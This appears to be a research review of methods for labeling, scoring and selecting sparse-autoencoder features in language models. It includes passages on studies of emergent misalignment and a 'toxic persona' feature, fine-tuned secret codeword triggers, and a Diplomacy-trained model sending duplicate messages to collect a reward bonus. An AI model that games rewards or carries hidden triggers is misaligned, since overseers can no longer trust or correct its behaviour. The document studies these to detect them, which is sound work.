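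The experts made little use of the scores. One ignored them, thinking they reflected ambiguous passages more than bad labels, and another said they hardly affected any decision. The third consulted them to confirm good labels but never changed a judgment because of them. One expert wanted to type in new text and see whether the feature fired, which an investigator agent can do but DECODE doesn't allow.

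### Routing features before anyone labels them

Another approach is to sort the features first and choose a labeling method for each group. The researcher who tested labels from natural language autoencoders also proposed a three-tier protocol of this kind. It takes a window of tokens around the strongest activation in each of a feature's top passages, turns each window into a vector eᵢ with a small embedding model, and averages the similarity over all pairs:

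c = 2 / (n(n − 1)) · Σᵢ<ⱼ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)

If the windows at or just before the strongest token are similar, the feature probably responds to particular words. If the windows just after it are similar, the feature probably predicts particular words. Either kind goes to a method that needs little compute, such as a small model or a program that counts tokens. If neither group is similar enough, the protocol compares wider windows that include the text on both sides. If those are similar enough, the feature goes to a frontier model for ordinary labeling. Otherwise it goes to a person, possibly with help from a natural language autoencoder. In a hybrid system, an agent could take the person's place.

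The researcher hasn't tested the three tiers or proposed a value for the threshold, but did build and test a related protocol called the Auto-Interpretability Router (AIR). AIR uses the same explainer for every feature but varies the evidence it gives the explainer. It chooses among eight kinds of evidence, including the strongest token alone, the token before or after it, windows of three lengths, and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. Its score is higher when the examples resemble one another more than random examples do, and lower when they resemble the whole pool, because very common tokens give little information about a feature.

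The test used 500 random features from transcoders for Gemma 3 27B. A transcoder is a relative of an SAE that learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote and scored the labels. AIR scored slightly higher on fuzzing than Neuronpedia's standard method. It used about a ninth as many tokens as that method and about a sixtieth as many as OpenAI's older method.

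One feature fires on the slash in "coffee/tea" but not on other slashes. Neuronpedia's method used the strongest token and produced the label "or", which scored 0.45. AIR detected that a lone slash was too generic and gave the explainer a short window of text instead. Its label, "coffee or tea, case insensitive", scored 0.90.

AIR failed on a feature that fires on the "O" in big O notation, which describes how an algorithm's running time grows. It classified the feature as needing only its strongest token, so the explainer received just a series of O's and produced the label "exclamations of surprise or uncertainty". The "stop" feature could be mislabeled in the same way, since its strongest token is always "stop". A router can therefore assign a feature to the low-compute route with high confidence and leave out context needed to label it correctly.

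The accuracy result is less convincing than the saving in tokens. The researcher tried nine embedding models and reported the best, although all nine beat the older methods. A filtered version of AIR did much better, but it dropped the features that the researcher expected to score badly, so its average covers an easier set. This filter may be the most useful part for triage. Without any language model calls, it finds features whose examples have nothing in common, such as one that fires on African history, database documentation, Python code and guides to Venice. A designer can then decide whether to assign an agent to these features or just note that they have no clear label.

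### Scores change when the pipeline draws new passages

A fixed threshold only makes sense if a label would get roughly the same score on a second run. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested this on SAEs for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, aiming for about 250 features per experiment. They varied the body of text, the random draw of passages, the explainer, and the wording of the label, one at a time. They used Gemini Flash for all the scoring.

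They measured stability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

An ICC of 1 means each feature gets the same score every time. Near 0, the scores are almost no help in telling which features have better labels. Sampling error can push the estimate slightly below 0. Van der Ben and colleagues call 0.75 good and anything below 0.50 poor.

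| What changed | Detection, Pythia / Apertus | Fuzzing, Pythia / Apertus | Simulation, Pythia / Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body of text | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.03 / 0.16 |
| Draw of passages | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.02 / −0.05 |
| Explainer | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.57 / 0.44 |
| Wording of the label | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.86 / 0.93 |

Detection and simulation scores stay consistent when only the wording changes, but drawing new passages ranks the features in a nearly unrelated order. Fuzzing scores are inconsistent in every row. Some variation between bodies of text is reasonable, since a feature for Python syntax should behave differently on Wikipedia. But scores also disagreed between the Pile and C4, which both contain general web text.

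Averages hide these changes: on Pythia, mean detection stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across all four bodies of text, even though the scores of individual features rose and fell. The ten features with the best detection scores on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as chance would predict. Reading the labels doesn't reveal the problem either, because they stayed similar in meaning while their scores changed.

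An ICC of 0.18 is very low for triage. If the scores followed a normal distribution, only about 16% of the labels in the worst tenth on one draw would be in the worst tenth on the next, compared with 10% by chance. A system that flagged the worst tenth would therefore pick features mostly by luck.

Averaging scores over several draws makes them more reliable. If one draw has reliability ρ, the Spearman–Brown formula from test theory gives the reliability of the average of k independent draws as kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ). Reaching a reliability of 0.75 would take about 14 draws on Pythia, where one draw has a reliability of 0.18, and about 40 on Apertus, where one draw has 0.07. Scoring every feature that many times would take a lot of compute, so it may be better to use a lenient cut-off on one draw and rescore only the labels near or below it.

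A cut-off is also specific to the text it was set on. Mean simulation scores on Pythia ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across bodies of text, so a cut-off of 0.6 could be above the average in one pipeline and below it in another. van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the scoring on new draws before relying on it, and treating an ICC below 0.5 as a warning. They tested one layer per model and a single scorer, so other pipelines may be more or less stable.

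### Rules that score well without reading the label

Even a stable score could measure the wrong thing. Chen looked at 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. The activating passages were 17 tokens long, and in 91% of them the middle token had the strongest activation. The non-activating passages had marks elsewhere. Chen wrote a rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token has a mark. The rule doesn't use the label, but its balanced accuracy was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that were given the labels.

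Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens the pipeline marked, so Chen had to rebuild the marks from the pipeline's code and infer which version was used. The rule would still score 0.880 if the marks on the non-activating passages were placed at random. Another rule only counts marks, so it doesn't require knowing which tokens were marked. Non-activating passages had 3.6 marks on average and activating ones had 1.9, and this difference alone gave a score of 0.969.

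Delphi has a similar problem. Its current version always marks the same position in non-activating passages, and a rule that uses only that position scores 0.978. Chen also found that Delphi uses the same random seed to draw passages for labeling and testing. As a result, the explainer had already received 10 of the 50 test passages for every feature, which gives labels an unfair advantage on those passages.

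A shortcut in the data doesn't mean that the scorers used it. The language models usually gave the right answer on the few stored items where the middle-token rule gave the wrong one (16 for each of three scorers). Chen couldn't determine whether the models used the number of marks.

Chen also compared how one scorer, a commercial model called Jev, rated 49 features on the stored passages and on natural text cut at random points. The mean simulation score fell from 0.48 to 0.33, and 44 of the 49 scored lower. But the order of the features stayed fairly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.73. The natural passages were also longer and included more random text, so the shortcut may not explain the whole drop.

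A threshold of 0.4 would pass the average label on one set of passages and fail it on the other, even though the labels were the same. On this evidence, flagging the lowest-scoring tenth of labels would be safer than flagging everything below a fixed score. Chen's result looks more encouraging than the near-zero ICCs for simulation in van der Ben and colleagues. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because they used different scorers and passages, and Chen held the labels fixed and compared ranks. A designer would still be wise to check that the ranking holds on a new draw of passages.

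Chen recommends reporting every score alongside the score of the best rule that ignores the label. Shuffling the labels is another useful control. On the natural passages, Jev scored 0.33 with the right labels and 0.01 with labels from other features, so it must have been using the labels' content. A triage system could run the same test on each feature and flag any label that scores no better than a few labels taken from other features in the dictionary.

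### A worked example with 100,000 features

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose that 10% of the labels in a dictionary of 100,000 features are bad in a way that an agent could fix, and that a flag is applied to 70% of the bad labels and 10% of the good ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad label | 7,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Good label | 9,000 | 81,000 | 90,000 |
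| Total | 16,000 | 84,000 | 100,000 |

The escalation rate is 16%. Of the 16,000 investigations, 9,000 go to good labels, and 3,000 bad labels stay in the database. Good labels are so much more common that wrongly flagging 10% of them produces more flags than the bad labels do, even though the flag looks fairly accurate.

A second flag with the same error rates could help if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. In that case, investigating only features with both flags would cut the wasted investigations to 900 but leave 5,100 bad labels unchecked. Investigating features with either flag would leave only 900 bad labels unchecked but waste 17,100 investigations. In practice, detection and fuzzing will tend to fail on the same features because they often use the same passages and the same scorer. Pairing a detection score with a check on output effects would probably make the mistakes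 more independent.

Noisy features make the queue much longer. Suppose that 45,000 of the 90,000 other features are noisy, as the shares from Kim and colleagues suggest, and that 40% of those get flagged. That adds 18,000 investigations of features that may have no good label. With the 7,000 bad labels and 4,500 good labels flagged by mistake, the queue grows to 29,500 investigations, fewer than a quarter of which can lead to a better label. Filtering out features with incoherent examples before the agent starts could therefore save more work than a better score threshold would, though it might also remove some output-centric features that an agent could explain.

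A real system wouldn't know any of these rates in advance. It can estimate how many bad labels the flag misses by having the agent check a random sample of features that no signal flagged. One of Kim and colleagues' experts suggested a similar check on a random sample of the classifier's confident decisions. In the original table, 500 such features should include about 18 bad labels. If a careful check found 60, the flag would be missing about 10,000 bad labels instead of 3,000.

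## Selecting features that bear on a question

Some features are worth investigating for what they may reveal, even if their labels are already good. For example, someone who wants to know why a model gives harmful medical advice needs the features behind that advice, and many of those may already have decent labels. A system can find a short list of relevant features by searching the labels, comparing activations between groups of prompts, comparing the model before and after further training, or tracing an output back to the features that contributed to it.

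### Searching the labels

Label search takes almost no compute, because the labels already exist. A person or an agent types "French" and gets every feature whose label contains the word or means something similar.

The search fails when the label is wrong. One feature in the first layer of a Gemma 2 model had a stored label about knowledge and understanding, particularly of technology and troubleshooting. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had an agent test the feature and concluded that it responds to informal French phrasing. A search for "French" would miss this feature, and a search for "troubleshooting" would wrongly return it. Output-centric features are also easy to miss, because most stored labels describe only the text that activates a feature.

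Quality flags can't fully make up for this. They may eventually send the French feature to an agent, but someone with a question about French needs the feature now and has no way of knowing it exists.

### Comparing groups of prompts

A researcher can avoid labels altogether by writing sets of prompts that differ in the thing of interest, such as French and English text, and looking for features that fire more on one set. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando automate this with FeatureFinder, one half of a system called InterpAgent. The other half, FeatureExplainer, investigates the features that FeatureFinder selects. FeatureFinder works as follows:

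1. **Activation matrix.** It runs the prompts through the model and fills a table with one row per prompt and one column per feature. Each entry is a single number, such as the feature's average activation over the last few tokens.
2. **Normalization.** It rescales each row and takes logarithms, so that a few huge activations don't dominate.
3. **Neighbor graph.** It compresses each row to at most 200 numbers using principal component analysis, links each prompt to its 15 nearest neighbors, and divides the resulting graph into clusters.
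4. **Rank-sum test.** For each feature, it ranks all the prompts by activation and tests whether one group's prompts rank higher than the rest.
5. **False-discovery correction.** It adjusts the p-values for the number of features tested.
6. **Effect-size filter.** It keeps features with an adjusted p-value below 0.001 and a large enough difference between the groups.
7. **Model judge.** A language model screens the remaining features for specificity and relevance.

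The rank-sum test amounts to comparing every prompt in the group with every prompt outside it. U is the number of these pairs in which the group's prompt has the higher activation. With n₁ prompts in the group and n₂ outside it, U / (n₁n₂) is about 0.5 if the feature doesn't distinguish the two sets and 1 if it separates them perfectly. Only the order of the activations matters, so one very large activation can't produce a hit by itself.

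### Why the number of features matters

Suppose a researcher tests all 131,072 features of a dictionary at p = 0.05, and none of them truly differs between the groups. About one in twenty, or 6,550 features, will still look like hits by chance. Liu and colleagues' agent used 0.76 million tokens per feature, so investigating all 6,550 at that rate would take about five billion tokens and find nothing relevant.

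A stricter threshold reduces the number of false positives, but the researcher still can't judge from the threshold alone how far to trust the list. At p = 0.001, about 131 features would still pass by chance. They would be a small share of the list if 2,000 features pass, but most of it if only 150 do.

FeatureFinder uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sets the threshold from the data. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

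p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k / m) · q

The first k features then pass. Here q is the false discovery rate, the average share of false hits the researcher will accept. With q = 0.05 and 131,072 features, exactly 100 features can pass only if the hundredth-smallest p-value is at most 0.000038. About five features would fall below that value by chance, which is 5% of the 100.

This guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or positively correlated, which may not be true of SAE features. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses model-X knockoffs, whose guarantee allows any dependence between features. The method creates a decoy of each feature that has the same statistical relationships with the other features but adds no information about the outcome. A feature is selected only if its measured importance exceeds its decoy's by a wide enough margin. However, the researcher has to know or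 estimate how the features' activations are distributed.

A real difference can also be too small to matter. With 1,000 prompts in one group and 8,000 in the other, an ordinary t-test gives p < 0.001 for a difference of only 0.11 standard deviations. FeatureFinder therefore requires a Cohen's d (the difference in means divided by the pooled standard deviation) of at least 0.3. It also sets minimums for the test score and for the ratio between the groups' activations.

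### What FeatureFinder kept

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ran FeatureFinder on prompts from five groups of languages, using the first layer's dictionary. Thousands of features passed the statistical filters, but the model judge kept only 0.2 to 4.0% of them.

| Language group | Passed the statistics | Kept by the judge | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semitic | 3,394 | 6 | 0.2% |
| Romance | 2,453 | 18 | 0.7% |
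| East Asian | 1,182 | 7 | 0.6% |
| Germanic | 753 | 30 | 4.0% |
| Slavic | 571 | 8 | 1.4% |

The thresholds were strict enough that chance can't explain most of the 3,394 Semitic candidates. But Arabic and Hebrew prompts differ from the others in script, in how the model splits words, and perhaps in subject. A feature that responds to any of these differences will pass, even if it also fires on plenty of other text. The correction protects against chance results but not irrelevant differences, so most of the selection depends on the judge.

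The 69 remaining features fired more on their own languages than on random controls, but this check adds little because FeatureFinder had selected them for that kind of difference. It also can't show how many good features the judge rejected.

The neighbor graph's contribution isn't entirely clear, because the paper's main text describes tests between labeled groups of prompts, while its appendix describes tests between clusters. The clusters match the labels only loosely. On 10,000 prompts in 20 languages, they scored 0.315 on a measure where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance, compared with 0.130 and 0.118 for two standard clustering methods. In a smaller test with 17 languages, the default settings produced 271 clusters and a score of 0.024.

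FeatureFinder also needs a person or a model to supply the right prompts. If none of them contains "don't stop" or "won't stop", the "stop" feature stays at zero in every group, so FeatureFinder can't find it. If all the harmful prompts are questions and all the harmless ones are statements, features for question marks will pass. The choice of layer also matters. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando looked for features that mark harmful content and found none at layer 0, one at layer 8 and three at layer 11.

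### Letting a classifier choose

FeatureFinder tests each feature separately, so it can return twenty features that all carry the same information. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a classifier on all the features together to separate human from AI writing. Training penalizes every nonzero weight, which pushes the classifier to drop features that add no information beyond what the others provide.

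They also removed every feature whose label scored 0.7 or less at predicting its activation, so that people could read the classifier's reasons. With an existing Gemma dictionary, this filter weakened the detector on one set of unfamiliar text. At a setting that wrongly flags 5% of human documents, the detector caught 82% of AI documents before the filter and 61% after. The filter made almost no difference with dictionaries that Dugan and colleagues had trained further on this kind of text.

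The drop with the existing dictionary suggests that some poorly labeled features carried information about the question. Those features would be good candidates for an agent to investigate, since they are relevant and nobody knows what they mean. A system that filters by label quality before relevance would discard them.

### Following behavior through a training run

Group comparison can also show how a model's behavior changes during training. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-235B by reinforcement learning to play Diplomacy, a seven-player board game whose players negotiate, form alliances and sometimes betray each other. They rewarded the model mostly for gaining territory. A reward curve shows whether the model is improving but not what it does differently, and the game records are long to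 read, at about 50,000 tokens each.

Yan and colleagues ran 900 game records through a separate model, Gemma 3 27B, and noted which of its 262,000 features fired on the player's own text, in effect using the features as automatic tags. They never looked inside the model they were training. For each Gemma feature, they summarized its activity in a game in four ways and correlated each summary with the training step in two ways. That makes about 2.1 million correlations, so a high one isn't strong evidence by itself.

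They labeled the leading features and had a language model rate how much each one revealed about the player's behavior. Many features weren't interesting alone, so another model call grouped related ones into "meta-features". For example, four features that included references to Napoleon, empire and royal titles became the hypothesis that the player increasingly adopted an imperial persona.

For comparison, Yan and colleagues also had language models summarize the games and propose hypotheses from the summaries. Three developers of the Diplomacy environment rated hypotheses from each source without knowing which source they came from. Yan and colleagues then tested whether a hypothesis helped readers tell which of two short excerpts came from later in training. The readers were language models in one test and 32 people in another.

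| Source of the hypothesis | Mean helpfulness rating (0 to 1) | Helped language models | Helped people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.90 | 3 of 14 | 1 of 6 |
| Meta-features | 0.85 | 26 of 29 | 7 of 12 |
| Single features | 0.63 | 9 of 20 | Not tested |

The experts liked the hypotheses from summaries best, but those helped least in practice. Part of the reason may be that the excerpts were only 250 tokens long. It is hard to tell from a few paragraphs whether the player becomes more willing to take risks, but easy to spot an imperial title.

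Five of the twelve meta-features left people less accurate than they were without a hint. One of these was that the player increasingly negotiated in foreign languages, but several of the excerpt pairs contained no foreign language. Even if the label was right, it could mislead someone who expected to see the behavior in every late excerpt.

The human results are rough, with only 277 responses for 18 hypotheses, or about 15 each. Yan and colleagues describe comparing answers on identical pairs with and without the hypothesis, but they measure every reported gain or loss from nearly the same baseline of 48%. This suggests that they pooled the baseline answers, in which case some hypotheses may look good or bad because of how hard their excerpts were.

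They also gave ten of the hypotheses to an untrained player as advice. Its average score rose from 38.2 to 43.7, and they report a p-value of 0.006. That p-value fits 20 games per condition, but they describe ten. If the reported spreads are standard deviations, ten games per condition would give a p-value just above 0.05.

The most convincing findings are those Yan and colleagues could check directly. The reward included a small bonus for sending messages, and one feature showed that the player had started sending duplicates. While investigating this, they found that the player was also writing duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. A plain text search confirmed both habits. Another feature tracked whether the player correctly used the tool for ending a phase of the game. It separated a successful run from a failed one starting at batch 6, while their rewards didn't diverge until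 batch 9. There was only one run of each kind, so we can't tell how often such a warning would be right.

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

If fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) has changed a model's behavior, a researcher can run the same prompts through the old and new versions and see which features changed. This is called model diffing. OpenAI researchers used it to study emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, starts behaving harmfully in unrelated conversations.

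In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they started with a dictionary of 2.1 million features for GPT-4o and narrowed it to ten.

| Stage | Features left | Selection rule |
|---|---|---|
| Full dictionary | 2.1 million | Every feature at the model's middle layer |
| Activation change | 1,000 | Largest average increase after fine-tuning |
| First steering test | 40 | Most misalignment at one fixed strength |
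| Second steering test | 10 | Most misalignment at a strength tuned to each feature |

They first averaged each feature's activation over 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and subtracted the original model's average from the fine-tuned model's. They then turned up each of the 1,000 features with the largest increases in the original GPT-4o and graded the model's answers. For the best 40, they tried 15 strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and used the highest one that kept incoherent answers to 10% or less. Without that limit, a feature could score well just by making the model incoherent.

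The strongest feature, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" feature, fires on quotes from morally questionable characters and on prompts that ask the model to play a character without rules. Turning it up made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil villain, and turning it down in the misaligned models made them behave better.

The first ranking was a poor guide to importance. The toxic persona feature ranked tenth, and none of the nine features that had increased more made the final list. The other nine features on that list ranked between 31 and 573. An agent that checked only the top 100 would have found four of the ten, although those four included the three strongest.

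The researchers selected the features by steering and interpreted them only afterward, so labels played no part in the selection. This probably mattered, because someone searching labels for signs of misalignment would have passed over two of the finalists, one described as "misc. fiction/narration" and the other as about first-person narrative.

The researchers acknowledge that the method had a large advantage because they already knew what the bad behavior was and had prompts that triggered it. To see what would happen without those prompts, they repeated the first ranking using only examples from the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona feature ranked 58th and three sarcasm features also made the top 100, but two of the ten finalists fell out of the top 1,000. The steering tests would still have required a way to recognize misalignment.

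Ranking by increase also leaves out features that fine-tuning weakens. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the features that decreased most after training on bad advice. Several were related to a helpful assistant persona and were causally linked to aligned behavior. A search for what went wrong should therefore cover both ends of the ranking.

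### Using labels to shorten the funnel

Steering 1,000 features takes a lot of model runs. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of runs by reading the features' labels after ranking them and before steering. They worked with four open models, and compared each misaligned model with a version trained on good advice from the same field rather than with the original model. A feature that increases just because the training data is about medicine should increase in both and cancel out.

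The team took the 200 features with the largest increases and the 200 with the largest decreases in each of three fields. Most of the labels had nothing to do with alignment, so they picked about 30 features per model whose labels mentioned topics such as jailbreaks, manipulation, sarcasm or refusal. About 20% of these candidates caused misalignment when turned up. One Gemma 3 feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% for the fine-tuning itself.

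Vetter and colleagues also tested whether reading the labels had helped. In each of three models, they steered 50 random features from the same pool. At the best strength that kept the answers coherent, the random features gave average misalignment rates of 0.06 to 0.20%, while the features chosen by label gave 2.2 to 4.6%. A feature's place in the activation ranking didn't correlate with its effect.

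The random features also suggest how much the labels missed. If the pool had contained many powerful features with misleading labels, a few should have turned up among the 150, but almost none did. So label search seems to work well once another method has narrowed the dictionary to a few hundred features, at least for a behavior as distinctive as this one. The test can't detect causal features that never entered the pool.

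### Tracing an output back to features

A feature can be very active without affecting the answer. Attribution estimates how much each active feature contributed to a particular output, such as a misaligned reply. Let L be a score for that output, for instance the log-probability of the reply. If a feature has activation a and direction d, removing it changes the model's activations x by −a·d. A standard approximation for the feature's contribution to L is then

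attribution = a · (d · ∇ₓL)

where ∇ₓL is the gradient, which describes how L responds to a small change in each number in x. One forward and one backward pass through the model are enough to score every feature in a dictionary, whereas steering needs separate runs for each one.

Suppose one feature has an activation of 8 but its direction barely affects the output (d · ∇ₓL = 0.01), so its attribution is 0.08. Another has an activation of only 1.5 but a much larger effect per unit, 0.4, so its attribution is 0.6. Ranking by attribution instead of activation therefore puts the second feature above the first.

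*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) introduced attribution to OpenAI's work on misalignment, which had previously used activation differences for the initial selection of features. Vetter and colleagues found that activation change didn't predict steering effects, which is a good reason to try attribution.

Attribution also has limitations. The formula assumes that L changes linearly as the feature goes to zero, which may be far from true for a strongly active feature. Two features that back each other up can both score near zero, because removing either one alone changes little. The scores also apply only to the outputs the researcher chose, so the list won't include a feature behind a behavior that never appeared in them. It therefore makes sense to use attribution for an initial selection and confirm the leading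 features by steering.

### Concepts missing from the dictionary

All four routes can return only features that the SAE has learned. OpenAI trained its 2.1-million-feature dictionary on GPT-4o's activations on pre-training text, expecting that the representations behind emergent misalignment would already exist before fine-tuning. The persona features suggest that this expectation was right. The approach is less likely to work if fine-tuning teaches the model something new, such as a secret codeword that triggers bad behavior. The dictionary might have no feature for the codeword, and the search would return the dictionary's nearest features, with plausible labels.

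A researcher can check for this when comparing two versions of a model. Let δ be the average change in the model's activations after fine-tuning, and δ̂ the average change in the SAE's rebuilt version of them. The share of the change that the dictionary misses is

‖δ − δ̂‖² / ‖δ‖²

If this value is close to 1, the features miss most of what fine-tuning changed, and an agent investigating them is probably looking in the wrong place. A low value is only partly reassuring, because the features may still miss a rare trigger that accounts for very little of the average change.

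## How an agent investigates one feature

The agent starts with the label the pipeline has already stored for the feature and some passages where the feature fires. It treats the label as one hypothesis among several. For each hypothesis, it writes text that should activate the feature and similar text that shouldn't, runs both through the model under study, and compares the activations with its predictions. It then drops or rewrites the hypotheses that failed and tests again, until one holds up or the budget runs out.

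The quality of the test depends mostly on the negative sentences, which shouldn't activate the feature. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) reports that automatic labels tend to be too broad, and that negative sentences are better at proving a label wrong when they are close in meaning to the positive ones. An agent can write such sentences, for example one about a bus stop for the "stop" feature, while a pipeline has to find them among its stored passages.

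Three systems for language models, SAGE, FeatureExplainer and DAFI, run versions of this loop. Their papers report large improvements over one-shot labels, but each uses its own measure of label quality.

### How SAGE narrowed "n't" to "can't"

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) investigates one feature in layer 23 of Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The feature had a label about English negative contractions using "n't". The system divides the work among four roles: Explainer, Designer, Analyzer and Reviewer. GPT-5 plays all four, with different instructions for each.

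The Explainer reads the ten passages that activate the feature most strongly and writes four hypotheses. Each must be specific enough to test, and at least one must concern what doesn't activate the feature. The Designer then writes a short test text for each hypothesis. After the model processes the text, the Analyzer reads the activations and makes one of four decisions.

| Decision | When the Analyzer makes it | What happens next |
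|---|---|---|
| Accept | The text activates the feature strongly, as predicted | SAGE keeps the hypothesis for the final label |
| Reject | Repeated tests fail | SAGE drops the hypothesis |
| Refine | The prediction is partly right | The hypothesis gets new wording and a new test |
| Refute | The activations contradict the prediction | The hypothesis stays, and a different test looks for the reason |

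"Refute" is a confusing name for the last decision, since the hypothesis survives it.

SAGE tested the "n't" feature on "won't" in its second test and "don't" in its tenth. Activation was zero both times, although the feature should have fired on both words if the original label was right. According to SAGE's final label, the feature fires on the end of "can't", regardless of the punctuation or line breaks around it. The original label would have been an easy mistake if most of the strongest passages contained "can't".

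Once SAGE has accepted or rejected every hypothesis, the Reviewer looks for gaps in the evidence. It can request two or three more tests per hypothesis, in up to three rounds of review. It then combines the accepted hypotheses into a label. If two unrelated hypotheses are accepted, the label includes both. Delphi's explainer can't do this because its instructions forbid it to list alternatives.

Negative results can go into the label too. A Gemma 2 feature had a label about synchronization in multithreaded code, especially locks. SAGE confirmed that the feature fires on lock constructs in Python, C++ and Java. It then tested "He turned the lock on the door", and the feature stayed at its baseline. SAGE revised the label to say that it excludes ordinary uses of "lock".

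Labels like this can become too detailed to be useful. SAGE's label for one early-layer Qwen feature covers lowercase "amnesty", along with "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong", but excludes "Ingolstadt", "Amsterdam" and "hamster". This is close to a list of test results, which may be accurate for every word SAGE tried but gives a reader little help predicting what the feature will do on a new one.

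### How much better SAGE's labels scored

Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's standard method on 120 features, ten chosen at random from each of four layers in three models. Both methods used GPT-5 and the same stored passages, so any difference should come mostly from the loop.

For generative accuracy, a language model writes new sentences from the label, and a sentence succeeds if the feature's strongest activation on it is more than half of the highest activation in the ten stored passages. Predictive accuracy is the simulation score on held-out passages with high, medium and low activations. The table shows averages over each model's four layers.

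| Model | Generative accuracy, Neuronpedia | Generative accuracy, SAGE | Predictive accuracy, Neuronpedia | Predictive accuracy, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

Generative accuracy roughly doubled, while predictive accuracy rose much less, probably because SAGE selects labels using nearly the same test that defines generative accuracy. SAGE keeps a hypothesis if text written from it activates the feature strongly, and generative accuracy is how often text written from the label does so.

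Like generation scoring, generative accuracy can't detect a label that is too narrow. If the "can't" feature also fired on "cannot", the label "can't" could still get a perfect score. Since SAGE works largely by narrowing labels, a fair test would need to detect when a label has become too narrow.

Predictive accuracy is therefore the better evidence. The average rose from 0.64 to 0.71, and SAGE was at least as good in all twelve combinations of model and layer, which is unlikely to be chance. But the improvement on Qwen3-4B was tiny, and ten features per layer are too few to support claims about particular layers. Han and colleagues emphasize a 458% improvement in layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20B, where generative accuracy went from 0.12 to 0.67, but the percentage is that large mostly because the starting accuracy was so low.

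Holding more hypotheses at once seems to help only a little. In a separate experiment, going from five initial hypotheses to ten raised predictive accuracy from 0.648 to 0.664, and going to fifteen raised it to 0.667. (This part of the paper gives ten as the default number, while its description of the main experiment gives four.)

### FeatureExplainer's seven measures

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando designed FeatureExplainer, the half of InterpAgent that investigates features, to rank competing hypotheses instead of accepting or rejecting them one at a time. For each hypothesis, the agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls that shouldn't. It records the activations, then scores the hypothesis in seven ways.

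| Measure | How it scores a hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Detection F1 | A language model uses the hypothesis to sort five activating and five non-activating examples |
| Fuzzing F1 | A language model judges whether marked tokens are the ones responsible, according to the hypothesis |
| Surprisal AUROC | A language model rates how well examples fit the hypothesis, and the score compares the two groups' average ratings |
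| Embedding similarity | The score compares how close the two groups' vectors are to the hypothesis's vector |
| t-test | The p-value for whether the activating group has higher activations |
| Cohen's d | The size of that difference in activations, in standard deviations |
| Judge rating | A language model rates from 0 to 10 how well the hypothesis fits the top examples |

The agent ranks the hypotheses on each measure and averages the ranks:

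r̄(h) = (1/7) · Σₘ rₘ(h)

where rₘ(h) is the rank of hypothesis h on measure m. The lowest average wins. Ranking avoids the problem of adding a p-value to a similarity score, but it discards the size of the differences. A label that narrowly beats another on four measures can outrank it despite losing badly on the other three.

After each round, the agent looks at the hypothesis's weakest measures for hints about what to change. For example, poor detection suggests that the hypothesis is too broad, and poor separation of the activations suggests that the hypothesis doesn't predict when the feature fires. New versions have to differ from earlier ones in both meaning and structure, so that the agent doesn't keep rewording the same idea. The agent stops when the same hypothesis still ranks first, the average rank improves by less than 0.5, and new controls reveal no further counterexamples.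 It also stops when it reaches the round limit.

If two hypotheses with different meanings both do well and neither beats the other across the measures, the agent flags the feature as polysemantic and reports both. This happened with a feature in layer 4 of Gemma 2. The label "coding snippets and equations" ranked first, and the one-shot label, about medical research and methodologies, came a close second. All four refined labels ranked below them. The agent had combined pharmacology with geometry, then added compound words, then Spanish word forms, and the second-to-last of these attempts ranked last. Repeated refinement didn't find the feature's meaning, but a reader who saw the flag would at least know not to trust a single label.

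Some of the measures are less informative than they look. The t-test and Cohen's d both depend on the same difference in activations, so that difference counts twice. The fuzzing score has a more serious problem. As the appendix defines it, a program marks one or two random tokens in each activating example, and the score is the share of examples for which the language model answers that the marked tokens are responsible. The right answer should usually be "no", but "yes" raises the score. If the code follows this definition, vague labels have an advantage, since almost any token is compatible with them.

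The results for the French feature from the previous section also show how noisy the tests are. All four refined labels describe informal French in discussions of technology, in nearly the same words, but their values for Cohen's d were 2.53, 2.24, 1.39 and −0.72. The negative value means that prompts meant to activate the feature activated it less than the controls did. Labels this similar shouldn't score so differently, so a good part of a label's score must depend on which test prompts the agent happens to write.

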